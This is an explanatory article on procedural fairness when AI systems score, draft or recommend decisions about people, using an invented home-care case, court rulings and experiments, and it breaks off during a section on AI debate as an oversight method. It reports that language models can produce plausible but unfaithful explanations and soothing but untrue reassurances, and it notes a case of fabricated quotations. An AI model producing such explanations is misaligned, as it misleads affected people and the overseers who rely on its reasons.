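# Procedural safeguards for decisions made jointly by humans and AI systems

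## What procedural safeguards are, and where AI enters a decision

Procedural safeguards are rules about how a court, public body or company reaches a decision about a person, not about what the decision should be. For example, a law that grants home care to people who cannot wash or dress alone is a rule of substance, while a requirement that the agency warn them and listen to their answer before it cuts their care is a rule of procedure. Lawyers developed these rules for human decision-makers who read papers and heard witnesses. Many decision-makers now also see the output of an AI system. The term "AI system" covers everything from a weighted checklist in software to a large language model, a program that writes text on request.

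In an invented case, Joan Hale has multiple sclerosis, and her county pays for 32 hours of home care a week. When she applies for another year, a nurse visits and fills in a questionnaire on what Hale can do for herself. The nurse ticks that Hale can prepare a meal, which is true on good days, but on bad days she cannot lift a pan. The nurse enters the answers into a scoring model, which puts Hale in a lower band of need than the year before. A language model then drafts a recommendation to cut her care to 20 hours, with two paragraphs of reasons, and a caseworker with a long queue of files reads the draft and signs it.

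Hale is the decision subject, the person whose interests the decision affects. The caseworker is the human decider, who holds the formal authority. The county is the deployer because it put both systems to use. The cut is an AI-assisted decision because a person made it after the systems had run. If it had taken effect without meaningful human involvement, it would be a solely automated decision.

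### Fair procedures and correct outcomes

Hale could complain that 20 hours are too few under the county's own rules and, separately, that nobody told her about the score or asked her about the meals. Either complaint can be valid without the other, because a careful hearing may still end in the wrong number of hours, and a caseworker who never opens the file may happen to choose the right number.

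*Procedural Justice* (Solum, 2004) uses three categories from the philosopher John Rawls. Perfect procedural justice requires an independent standard for the right result and a procedure certain to reach it. Rawls's example is dividing a cake equally by having the person who cuts it take the last slice. A criminal trial is imperfect procedural justice because the standard is clear, to convict the guilty and nobody else, but no set of rules always meets it. Pure procedural justice has no standard outside the procedure. For example, any distribution of money that results from a series of fair bets is fair.

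Decisions about benefits, credit and jobs mostly resemble the trial. Hale's case involves facts about what she can do and a rule about what follows from them, but no procedure is sure to apply the rule to those facts correctly. Her result is also hard to check. When a model predicts whether a released defendant will be arrested again, researchers can wait and count arrests, which is one reason Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, built their review of AI in judging around criminal risk scores. No later event will show whether 27 was the right number for Hale. When nobody can check the outcome directly, the case for accepting the decision has to rest more on how the county reached it.

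### The five guarantees

Notice means telling the person affected that a decision is pending or complete, what material it is based on, and what part an AI system played. The right to be heard means that the person can respond to that material before the decision is final, and that the decider must consider the response. An impartial decider has no stake in the result and has not settled on it in advance. Reasons are the grounds that the decider believes justify the decision, and a decision given with its reasons is a reasoned judgment. Review means that someone with the authority, time and information to change the result re-examines the decision. It is one part of contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision as wrong and have it changed.

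English law has long called the core procedural safeguards natural justice and expressed them in two Latin maxims, *audi alteram partem* (hear the other side) and *nemo iudex in causa sua* (no one may be a judge in his own cause). Courts applied the second strictly. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside decrees in favour of a canal company because the Lord Chancellor who had affirmed them owned shares in it, without asking whether the shares had swayed him. In the United States, the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments require due process before government takes a person's life, liberty or property. The minimum is notice, an opportunity to be heard and a neutral decider. An influential list by the judge Henry Friendly (1975) adds safeguards that courts grant only in some settings, such as cross-examination, counsel and written findings.

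In Europe, procedural safeguards are rooted in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to a fair trial. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, highlight two duties that Article 6 places on judges: to give reasons for their verdicts and to disclose the relevant documents the court holds. When they wrote, no ruling had clarified what either duty means for an AI system that assists a judge.

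### Who controls the evidence

In adversarial procedure each side gathers and presents the evidence for its own case, and a decider who belongs to neither side chooses between them. In inquisitorial procedure the decider runs the inquiry, collects the evidence and then rules. English and American trials are the standard example of adversarial procedure, and continental European trials of inquisitorial procedure. (The disclosure duty under Article 6 goes by the name "adversarial proceedings", confusingly, but courts with inquisitorial traditions owe it too.)

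In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker distinguished two kinds of control that people can have over a dispute (MacCoun 2005, *Voice, Control, and Belonging*). Process control is influence over the evidence and arguments the decider receives, and decision control is influence over the result. People who bargain with each other keep both. In mediation, they give up some process control but keep decision control. In an adversarial trial, they give up only decision control, and before an inquisitor they give up both.

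Thibaut and Walker then ran laboratory experiments to determine which of the two systems better serves justice (1975 book, reviewed by Diamond and Zeisel). They described various ways of settling a dispute to American students, without words like "judge" or "lawyer", and a strong majority picked the adversarial arrangement as the fairest. Later researchers found the same preference in European countries with inquisitorial courts. Lind (2017), in *Trust and fairness*, recalls that in the first of these studies, from 1974, disputants trusted the judge more when they had more control over the presentation of evidence. But MacCoun reports that adversarial fact-gathering gave the decider a more skewed sample of the available evidence than inquisitorial fact-gathering did, and that witnesses under adversarial questioning slanted their answers towards the side that had called them.

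Thibaut and Walker concluded that disputes about truth belong with an inquisitor and that disputes about interests, including all legal cases, belong in an adversarial trial. In *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, Sevier (2020) tested the assumptions behind this conclusion in three experiments with members of the public. Respondents associated inquisitorial procedure with accuracy and adversarial procedure with fair treatment, but they did not see all legal cases as alike. They saw a "whodunit" murder as mainly a question of truth and a dispute about whether someone had behaved reasonably as mainly a question of justice. They were more willing to accept a tribunal whose procedure matched the dispute.

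Hale's case involves a question of fact, whether she can lift a pan, and a question of judgment, how much help a person in her state should have. The procedure she gets is inquisitorial throughout, because the county's questionnaire determines what counts as evidence, its model weighs that evidence, and its employee makes the decision. A scoring model in such a procedure gives the deployer still more process control, since facts that have no box on the form are left out of the calculation. Notice and a hearing would return some of that control to her.

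### Three accounts of why procedure matters

The most obvious reason to hear Hale is that she knows about the pan. On this account, procedure has value because it reduces error. In the strict version proposed by the American legal economist Richard Posner, the best procedure minimises the cost of wrong decisions plus the direct cost of the procedure. If a hearing costs *c*, corrects a wrong decision with probability *p*, and a wrong decision costs society *L*, the hearing is worth holding only when *pL* is greater than *c*. Suppose a hearing costs $400 and corrects a wrong cut one time in twenty, and each wrong cut costs $6,000. The hearing saves $300 on average, so by this test the county should not hold it.

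In *Principle, Policy, Procedure*, Dworkin (1981) looked for a position between that calculation and a right to the most accurate procedure at any price. As Metikoš and van Domselaar reconstruct his argument, a wrong decision does a person moral harm in addition to distress, and savings to the public cannot simply outweigh that harm. On this view, the public may decide democratically how much to spend on avoiding the harm, provided that the risk of it falls equally on everyone.

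Both versions have to account for scale. A careless caseworker wrongs only the people in her own queue, but a flaw in a scoring model is repeated in every file the model scores, so small errors in minor cases can add up to a large one.

The error account cannot support a claim to a hearing when the hearing would make no difference. If a model without a hearing were as accurate as a caseworker with one, the account would give Hale no ground for asking to speak. How often hearings help is also an open question, because most people, and most lawyers, cannot audit a statistical model. The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale call this difficulty the transparency fallacy. It seems greater for flaws in the model than for flaws in its inputs, since Hale can say that the tick about meals is wrong without knowing any statistics.

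Dignitarian theorists start from the person instead. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that someone before a court is a responsible agent with a view of her own, and that officials who decide about her without informing and consulting her treat her as an object. On this view, the county wrongs Hale by cutting her hours without telling or consulting her, even if 20 hours is correct. But this demand may be too easy to satisfy. Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that if the aim is participation, a plausible explanation is enough, even if it lacks faithfulness, meaning that it doesn't match what actually produced the output. Critics call the result procedural fetishism. Hale could spend an hour disputing the two paragraphs that the language model wrote without affecting whatever produced her score. Defenders reply that human judges' stated reasons need not match their inner motives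 either, and nobody requires judges to prove that they do. This reply has some merit, but it assumes that a reason stops supporting the decision once it is refuted. That is true of a judge, who loses the judgment if she loses her stated ground on appeal, but Hale's score doesn't change when someone refutes a paragraph that played no part in producing it.

The relational account grew out of psychology. Tom Tyler and Allan Lind proposed that people read their treatment by an authority as information about their standing in the group, so they look for neutrality, good intentions and respect. Considerable evidence suggests that treatment matters. In the 1980s New Jersey sent small car-accident claims to non-binding arbitration to reduce its courts' workload. The share of cases that ended in private settlement fell from 92% to 45%, because people who would otherwise have settled took the hearing.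 The reason litigants gave most often was that they wanted to tell their side of the story. MacCoun reports that, among litigants in federal arbitration in nine states, the perceived fairness of the procedure predicted acceptance of an award better than the award's size did (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.20). These are correlations, but laboratory experiments support the same conclusion.

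These findings are also about perception. Tyler, in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, defines the field as the study of people's subjective evaluations of procedures. The philosophers Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie use the findings to argue that authorities have a duty to treat each person as a social and moral equal, which includes listening attentively even when the outcome cannot change.

MacCoun tells a story that any relational theorist has to answer. Lawyers had agreed on a settlement, but the plaintiff wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story and then accepted the settlement. The hearing had every sign of respect, although nothing she said could have affected the settlement. A language model makes such signals even easier to produce, since it can write courteous, attentive-sounding letters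 by the thousand.

Metikoš and van Domselaar side with the relational account, but add the condition that people with unequal money, time and skill must have an effective chance to contest the system's errors, which requires explanations that are faithful and specific to their case. They would accept some loss in a model's accuracy to get such explanations. Their condition reintroduces a concern for error, and it seems hard to object to the empty courtroom without that concern.

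### The roles an AI system can take

How much these safeguards matter in a given case depends on what the AI system does, and each role puts a different guarantee at risk. Courts already use several kinds of AI system to assist judges. Metikoš and van Domselaar describe INACIA, a Brazilian system that sorts cases by legal merit; OxRec, a Swedish system that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending; a pilot for Italian and Bulgarian judges that predicts outcomes; and a Rotterdam pilot that helps judges write criminal verdicts.

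| Role | What the system does | Guarantee under most strain |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Sorts cases, so that some get full attention and others little | Notice: the person may never learn that a sorting took place |
| Scoring | Turns recorded facts into a number or band | The right to be heard: she cannot answer a figure without knowing what went into it |
| Recommending | Proposes an outcome | An impartial decider: the human starts from an answer before hearing her |
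| Drafting | Writes the decision or its grounds | Reasons: the text may give grounds that the signatory never held |
| Arguing | Presents the case for one side, or for each | The right to be heard: the side with the better system may drown out the other |
| Reviewing | Re-examines an earlier decision | Review: a system that relies on the same records can repeat the same mistake |
| Deciding alone | Issues the decision | All five, and above all the right to be heard: no person considers her answer |

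In practice, AI can fill several of these roles in one decision. In Hale's case it scores, recommends and drafts, and the draft can make the score look better founded than it is. Scores are often quite crude. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, adds up nine weighted factors. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a systematic review of six pretrial instruments found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. AUC is the chance that a tool ranks a random person who goes on to have the predicted outcome above one who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Somebody must also choose the cut-off at which a number becomes "high risk" or "low need", which is a value judgement, not a statistical one. In Hale's case, the body that pays for the care makes that choice.

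Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that three questions should be kept separate: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a human, and whether decisions improve when a human receives its advice. A good answer to one does not settle the others. For example, an accurate risk score cannot improve decisions if judges ignore it. So far, risk scores have had at most modest effects on American pretrial and sentencing decisions.

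Their notation also helps show what a hearing adds to a decision. The model's prediction is *f*(*X*), a function of recorded facts *X*. The human's prediction is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* stands for relevant facts that nobody recorded and *ε* for noise, such as the decider's fatigue or a witness's manner. Hale's bad days are part of *U*. The model cannot take them into account, and neither can the caseworker if she reads only the draft. A hearing would bring them into the decision, along with some noise.

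## The right to know the case and to be heard

A hearing would bring Hale's bad days into the decision only if she knew what to talk about and the caseworker acted on what she said. Her right to be heard therefore has four parts. She has to learn that the county used AI systems, see the material they supplied, answer before the decision is final, and have the caseworker consider her answer, which the first three parts don't guarantee.

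The letter about Hale's 20 hours has a caseworker's signature and two paragraphs of ordinary prose, so nothing in it would make her suspect that a score was involved. In the opinion piece *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System*, the computer scientists Moore, Gill and colleagues (2025) argue that courts must inform all parties whenever an AI system's results contribute to a decision. They see little to worry about in grammar checkers, so the duty they propose concerns tools that can affect the result. A general statement that the county "uses automated tools" would be true of every file and give Hale nothing to answer. A useful notice would tell her that one system turned the nurse's answers into a score, that the score put her in a lower band, and that another system wrote the recommendation the caseworker signed.

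### What Hale would need to see

Suppose the scoring model adds points for the things a person cannot do, and a score of 40 or more puts them in the 32-hour band. Hale scored 41 last year and 38 this year. Being unable to reliably prepare a meal is worth three points. The tick about meals therefore explains the whole cut, but Hale can work that out only if she has all of these numbers.

| Material | What Hale could say with it | What she still would not know |
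|---|---|---|
| The nurse's recorded answers | The tick about meals is true only on good days | Whether the tick changed her band |
| Her score and the cut-off | She is two points short | Which answers cost her the points |
| The factors and their weights | Correcting the meals answer gives her 41 points and restores her band | Whether the weights make sense |
| Validation results | The model underrates people whose illness varies from day to day | Whether it underrated her |
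| The prompt and the draft | The county told the language model to justify a cut, so the draft is no independent assessment | How the score came about |

Seeing both the recorded answers and their weights would help Hale most. The answers alone would help a lot, but a questionnaire may have dozens of items, and without the weights she could use her hearing to dispute one that doesn't affect her score. Validation results are more useful to a charity or lawyer with many clients, since a single file cannot show that a model performs badly for a whole group. If the model is too complex for a simple list of weights, the county can still rerun it with the meals answer changed and tell Hale what happens to her score.

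She does not need the source code. Moore and colleagues think publishing it is not sufficient and generally not necessary. They ask for a description of the data and logic that the people affected can understand, independent tests, and a statement of how uncertain the output is, for example because the training data contain few similar people. They also prefer numbers to labels, since mock jurors who saw the label "high risk" greatly overestimated the probability it stood for. The label "lower need" has a similar problem, because it doesn't show that Hale is two points from the cutoff.

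Disclosing weights creates a risk that people will game them. A claimant who knows that the meals answer is worth three points has a reason to understate what she can cook. This is most troubling when the model relies on proxies, such as a car's colour as a sign of fast driving, because people can change a proxy without changing what it stands for. But Hale's ability to make a meal is close to what the law on home care is about, and the nurse can ask to see her kitchen. The risk of gaming seems a reason to check answers carefully, but a poor reason to keep their weights secret from the people they describe.

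A correction can do more if it is made early. If the nurse shows Hale the completed form at the end of the visit, Hale can correct the tick before any model has used it. Once the language model has written its draft, Hale has to overcome a recommendation that the caseworker has already read. After the cut takes effect, she has to argue her case while going without 12 hours of care a week.

Then someone has to consider what Hale says. The scoring model has no field for a letter about bad days, so her letter can change the result only if the caseworker changes the recorded answer and reruns the model, or departs from the score. If the county's rules allow neither, her letter cannot affect the decision, just as the plaintiff could not affect hers by telling her story in an empty courtroom.

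### Two secret scores in court

A vendor may refuse to disclose a scoring model's weights because they are a trade secret. Two American courts considered such refusals within a year of each other and reached different conclusions.

Prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His presentence report included scores from COMPAS, a Northpointe tool that compares a defendant's criminal file and interview answers with data on a similar group. It rated his risk as high on all three of its scales. The report included a warning that such scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor cited them anyway, and the trial judge listed them among his reasons for ruling out probation.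 Loomis received consecutive terms totalling eleven years, six of them in confinement.

Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and could not check whether a secret method was accurate. His expert, David Thompson, testified that the trial court did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. According to Midpage's summary of *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the State replied that Loomis had seen his scores and the itemised answers and could have disputed any mistake in them.

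In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence, finding that the trial judge had independent grounds and so the scores had not determined the result. It also required warnings with future scores. One is that the vendor's claim of secrecy prevents disclosure of how the factors are weighed. Others concern the tool's validity. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* reports that the justices noted concerns about how the risk factors correlate with race, and that Wisconsin had not calibrated the software for its own population. These warnings give a judge a reason to discount the score but don't indicate by how much, and they don't help a defendant show that his own score is wrong.

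Houston's school district rated teachers with a "value-added" model from the software company SAS. The model compared the test-score growth of a teacher's students with the state average, and the district divided the result by its standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty). The district treated teachers who scored −2 or lower as ineffective and aimed to retain no more than 15% of teachers with ineffective ratings. The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine members.

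Texas law already gave teachers facing dismissal generous procedural rights: a representative, a hearing, cross-examination of every adverse witness and oral argument before the school board. But SAS withheld its algorithms from the district as well as the teachers, so none of the witnesses a teacher could cross-examine was able to explain her score. The district did not audit the scores or pay anyone else to do so. It conceded that teachers could not replicate their own scores, and the teachers' expert also failed to replicate them, even with far greater access to the code. When someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it.

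Federal precedent from 1970 entitled Houston's teachers to learn the cause of a dismissal in enough detail to show any error in it. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that the record amply supported the teachers' claim that the district had failed this test, and refused to dismiss the claim. The court concluded that when a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy" (quoted in Ravitch, 2017, *Audrey Amrein Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*). The vendor can then keep its algorithm secret, but the agency cannot use it to dismiss people. The case settled before trial. The American Federation of Teachers, the union's national body, said the settlement ended value-added dismissals in Houston in practice, because the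 district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

Both vendors kept their methods secret, so the weight of the score probably explains most of the difference in results. The Houston court noted in a footnote that the score in Loomis's case was a "non-determinative factor", whereas Houston had made low scores a stated ground for ending a teacher's contract. Loomis could also see the answers that went into his score, while the teachers could not reconstruct their scores. The cases were also at different stages. Loomis was trying to overturn a sentence that the trial judge said he would have imposed without the scores. The teachers needed only enough evidence to go to trial, with the court drawing inferences in their favour.

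The first distinction is weaker than it looks. The trial judge told Loomis that the COMPAS assessment identified him as a high risk to the community, and later explained that he had used it to corroborate his own findings. But if a score makes a judge more confident, it has influenced him, and the defendant needs a way to answer it. If the score had no influence, the judge did not need to see it. Deployers can also use the distinction to their advantage, since they can always have the human decider add that the result would have been the same without the score. Hale's county could say that its caseworker decides and the score only informs her, even though the score sets the band and the draft follows the band.

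The two cases also concerned different kinds of error. The Houston court considered a score accurate if working software had correctly calculated it from the right data, and treated whether the score measured good teaching as a separate question. Loomis mainly attacked the validity of the tool. Seeing his own answers could help him show that there was a clerical mistake, but not that the comparison group was wrong.

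A West Virginia case is closer to Hale's than either of these. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a 27-year-old woman with severe developmental disabilities whose Medicaid funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 when a vendor began using a proprietary algorithm. She could no longer stay in her family home. A federal court agreed with her due process challenge because the vendor had not disclosed any of the factors in its algorithm or explained her individual result.

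Even a person who wins disclosure may not be able to use it. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people in American public defence about forensic software, such as facial recognition and tools that interpret mixed DNA samples. Several had seen prosecutors and software companies withdraw the evidence once a judge allowed the defence to examine the tool. Withdrawal helps that defendant, but the tool can then be used in later cases without having been tested. The defenders also relied heavily on outside experts, who were hard to find and to pay. The interviews cover a small group from the defence side only, but the defendants they represent at least have lawyers, while Hale may well have to read the validation results by herself.

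### Judges who consult a chatbot

Loomis and the Houston teachers knew that a score existed, but people whose judge has consulted a chatbot may never find out that it was used. In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion after lawyers pointed out quotations that did not exist, and he later told a Senate inquiry that an intern had used ChatGPT. The parties would probably not have noticed a problem if the text had contained no obvious mistakes.

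Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a more open use of AI in ruling T-323 of 2024. A judge in Cartagena, deciding whether an autistic child's family should be exempt from fees for his treatment, had put legal questions to ChatGPT and reproduced the exchange in his judgment. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process because he had reached and reasoned his decision before he consulted the chatbot. It ruled that judges may use such tools for support but not to replace their own reasoning, and that they must disclose the use and verify the output. It also told the judiciary's governing council to write guidelines. As in Wisconsin, the decision stood because the AI's contribution had supposedly not affected the outcome, which leaves open what the parties may demand when it does.

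Guidance for judges in England and Wales, first issued in 2023 and revised in 2025, is less demanding. Under it, judges are personally responsible for material produced in their name, but they generally do not have to describe their research or preparatory work. This is reasonable for research into the law. Judges have always read textbooks without disclosing it, and if a chatbot leads a judge to a precedent, the judge can read and cite it, and the losing party can challenge it on appeal.

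In June 2024 a Dutch judge in Gelderland had to value the loss to a homeowner whose solar panels were shaded by a neighbour's extension. He used ChatGPT to help estimate how long such panels last. He was honest in naming the tool in his judgment, but a party who first learns of an estimate there can answer it only by appealing. Had he disclosed the estimate before ruling, either neighbour might have produced the manufacturer's warranty.

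So it seems parties should be able to comment, before the decision, on any AI output that supplies a fact or an assessment on which the result may depend. For a summary of evidence already on file, giving them a copy might be enough, since each side can quickly spot omissions. A judge should not decide on facts that a law clerk found privately outside the record, and a chatbot's estimate of how long a solar panel lasts also comes from outside the record. Parties should therefore see such an estimate, even though, as some judges will object, they don't see a clerk's memo.

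European human rights law supports the same conclusion but does not settle the question. Farooqui's *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* (the right to be judged by a human being) notes that the European Court of Human Rights requires a court to genuinely hear and consider the parties' arguments. Parties can hardly argue against material they have never seen, so the judge would have no such arguments to consider.

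### Whether a machine can hear

Farooqui goes further and argues that the right to a fair trial already implies a right to a human judge. The deepest version of this view holds that nobody can be heard by a machine, however much the deployer discloses. It draws on the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who held that what distinguishes adjudication from other ways of ordering society is how the affected party takes part, by "presenting proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in his favor." Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, quote him on the consequence, that whatever destroys the meaning of this participation destroys the integrity of adjudication. Step by step, the argument runs:

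1. Adjudication requires that the party can take part through proofs and reasoned arguments.
2. Taking part in this way has meaning only if the decider can respond to reasons.
3. A machine computes outputs from inputs and cannot respond to reasons.
4. A party before a machine therefore doesn't take part in the required way, and the process is not adjudication.

Waldron's demand that courts respect each person as someone with a view of her own also supports a similar conclusion. If showing such respect requires grasping that another person has a view, then a machine that computes without contemplating cannot show it, even if it reaches the right result.

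The first argument depends mostly on its third premise, where "respond to reasons" is ambiguous. It may mean understanding reasons as a person does, or only that good arguments change the result. The philosopher John Searle argued that a machine could produce perfect Chinese sentences by following rules without understanding them. Anyone who takes the second reading can reply that what matters to Hale is whether her point about the pan can restore her hours, regardless of what happens inside the system.

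Being heard also requires that the result change when an argument is good and stay the same when it is bad or irrelevant. A system that gave more hours to whoever wrote the longest letter would be open to influence, but it would not be hearing anyone. Chen and colleagues cite experiments from 2017 in which adding ungrammatical, distracting text cut the accuracy of some reading-comprehension programs from over 75% to 7%. Those programs were far weaker than current language models, so the figures are poor evidence about systems in use now, but adding irrelevant material is a sensible way to test them.

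By this standard, Hale's scoring model cannot give her a hearing because her argument is not among its inputs, and neither can a caseworker who signs without reading. A language model that received her letter and could change the recommendation might meet the standard, depending on how it handles testimony. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, doubt that it would do this well. They argue that more training on legal texts does not help a model decide whether someone was in a certain place at a certain time, and that rules on the burden of proof are often complex and unwritten. They ran no tests, so these weaknesses are likely but not demonstrated. Their concern is still relevant to Hale because no legal database records whether she can lift a pan on a bad day.

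The reply is weaker against Waldron's argument than against Fuller's. If respect for a person matters apart from the result, showing that her argument can change the result does not show that anyone respected her. But the same problem arises with many human deciders, so a right to a human judge does not by itself solve it. Farooqui would require human judges to make or "superintend" final decisions, but a judge can superintend many decisions without listening to anyone. He acknowledges this danger and insists that the human role be more than a rubber stamp.

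### The robot-court experiments

Farooqui also makes the empirical claim that people would not feel heard by a machine and would find even an accurate one unfair. Chen and colleagues had already tested a closely related question in two experiments.

In the first, in September 2020, 1,710 American adults each read one story about a man called John Smith. In one version he seeks a refund from an arbitrator for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens. In another he asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third he awaits sentence for manslaughter, because a bank teller died of a heart attack during his robbery. Smith always loses. The researchers randomly varied three other things:

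- The decider was either a human or an algorithm, and the story described both as highly competent.
- Smith either had a hearing or did not. Before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for it to consider.
- The decision was either interpretable, with a flowchart that anyone could follow to see how much each factor mattered, or too complex to describe in simple terms.

Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. An algorithm lowered the average rating by 0.47 points, a hearing raised it by 0.30 and an interpretable decision raised it by 0.31. None of these effects differed significantly between stories. For example, an algorithm did not lower ratings significantly more when ten years in prison were at stake than when the price of a camera was.

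In the first experiment, a hearing appeared to do less good before an algorithm than before a human, but the difference was not statistically significant. To detect such a difference, the second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail story and 5,086 participants. The main effects were similar to those in the first: −0.58 for the algorithm, +0.29 for a hearing and +0.30 for interpretability. A hearing raised ratings by an estimated 0.36 points before a human and 0.23 before an algorithm, but this difference was not significant either. Participants therefore saw some value in a hearing before an algorithm, though they may have valued it somewhat less than one before a human.

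Participants rated an algorithm that held a hearing and gave an interpretable decision about as fair as a human judge who did neither. Together, the two safeguards roughly offset the loss in perceived fairness from using an algorithm, an effect Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting". The comparison favours the algorithm because a human judge can also hold a hearing and explain the decision, and participants rated a judge who did both as fairer still.

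To find out why people rated the algorithm as less fair, the researchers also asked whether the decider had considered all the facts, whether it had understood Smith's perspective, how often it would be right, and whether Smith would feel he had had a chance to speak. They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate belief. If doubts about accuracy explained the whole gap, for example, people who thought the human and the algorithm equally accurate would also rate them equally fair. Perceived accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap, perceived thoroughness for 27%, understanding for 12%, and voice for only 2%.

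These percentages are less certain than the main results because the researchers randomly assigned the deciders but not the beliefs, so the analysis needs strong assumptions that nobody can verify. Participants also rated fairness before they answered the other questions, and some may have adjusted their view of the algorithm's accuracy to fit that rating. Still, all participants had read that the decider could predict risk with great accuracy, and they seem to have believed this less readily about the algorithm. Published evidence of its accuracy might change their minds.

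The experiments support half of Farooqui's claim about perceptions. Americans did find a machine judge less fair, but the inability to feel heard explained very little of the difference. The results do not affect Waldron's argument, which is about what respect requires, not what people notice. They also cannot show that a hearing before a machine is worth anything. Participants read that the computer transcribed Smith's words "for consideration by the algorithm", but they could not know whether those words would affect the decision, so they might have given a sham hearing the same ratings. Chen and colleagues warn that a deployer could stage long hearings that change nothing, or offer soothing but untrue explanations.

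The participants were also judging someone else's imaginary case, which a machine decided alone. Hale would be judging her own case, and her decision letter would have a caseworker's name at the bottom. Both experiments took place before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when a hearing before an algorithm meant talking to a machine that transcribed and scored the answers. A language model can ask Hale what happens on the days when she can't lift the pan, which would probably make her feel more heard even if her answer never reached the model that sets her band.

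## Adversarial argument: AI systems that argue opposite sides before a human

Joan Hale's county told a language model to justify cutting her care, and her caseworker read the argument it wrote. Her file contains no argument against the cut. A lawyer could have made one, but Hale doesn't have a lawyer. For very little money, the county could have a second language model argue for keeping her 32 hours and show the caseworker both arguments. AI safety researchers have tested similar arrangements on people since about 2022, in the hope that they will help humans supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

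### The conditions behind adversarial procedure

Opposing lawyers help a judge because each looks for weaknesses the other would rather hide. This works best if their interests are opposed, they are similarly skilled, both have access to the evidence, and the judge has not already taken a side. Two copies of one language model would meet some of these conditions better than two lawyers and others much worse.

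Equal skill is the easiest condition to meet, because two copies of a model are equally capable, whereas a county may send a lawyer against a claimant who has none. But the copies also share leanings. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, recorded the views of four models on 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, then had the models debate both sides. The models were more persuasive when they argued for the view they had already given. This helps the judge when the model leans towards the right answer, but it puts the debater assigned the right answer at a disadvantage when the model leans towards a wrong one. For example, if a model treats a tick in the meals box as conclusive, it will probably argue less well for Hale, whichever copy gets her side.

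Opposed interests are harder to reproduce. A lawyer has a client who can complain or hire someone else, while an AI debater has only an instruction. Developers also train models to be truthful, so two debaters may end up making the same case in different words. For this reason, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) told the debaters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* to keep to one consistent line of argument. In Hale's case, the county would write both instructions. It might tell one model to defend the assessment and the other to mention any concerns, which would weaken Hale's side from the start. She would have more reason to trust a debater she could instruct herself.

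Both copies can read the whole file, so neither can surprise the other with hidden evidence. But much of the value of having two sides in a trial comes from the evidence that each side gathers, and neither copy can visit Hale on a bad day. If the file doesn't mention her bad days, her debater can at most point out that the nurse visited only once. A debate about the file therefore can't replace a hearing, but it could make one more useful by showing Hale and the caseworker which facts are in dispute.

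Neutrality depends on the human who hears the arguments. Hale's caseworker works for the body that pays for the care, and she may have come to think that claimants exaggerate. Two recent experiments tested how debate affects people who already hold a view.

### How debate and consultancy work

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, in *AI safety via debate*. In its basic form it has four steps:

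1. Two AI systems of equal ability receive a question and one of two opposite answers each.
2. They argue for a fixed number of rounds, and each can attack what the other has said.
3. A judge, who is a human or a weaker AI system, reads the exchange. In some versions the judge can also ask questions.
4. The judge picks an answer, and the debater who defended it wins. If developers use the debate for training, the winner receives the reward.

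The proposal rests on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The judge doesn't need to know the answer or check everything. Suppose one debater tells Hale's caseworker that the questionnaire shows Hale can cook. The other replies that, according to page 40 of last year's file, she dropped a hot pan twice in one month. The caseworker can now check one page instead of reading the whole file. If the incidents aren't recorded on page 40, the first debater has a strong incentive to point that out.

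Adversarial argument is usually compared with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer and the judge questions it. Researchers assign the wrong answer about half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right about half the time. Hale's county already uses something close to consultancy, except that the caseworker cannot question the draft.

### Experiments with human judges

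Early results depended heavily on who could see the evidence. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. The same year Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters had no extra information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. A caseworker may see everything in Hale's file, but if she has no time to read it, she is in much the same position as a judge who cannot see the text.

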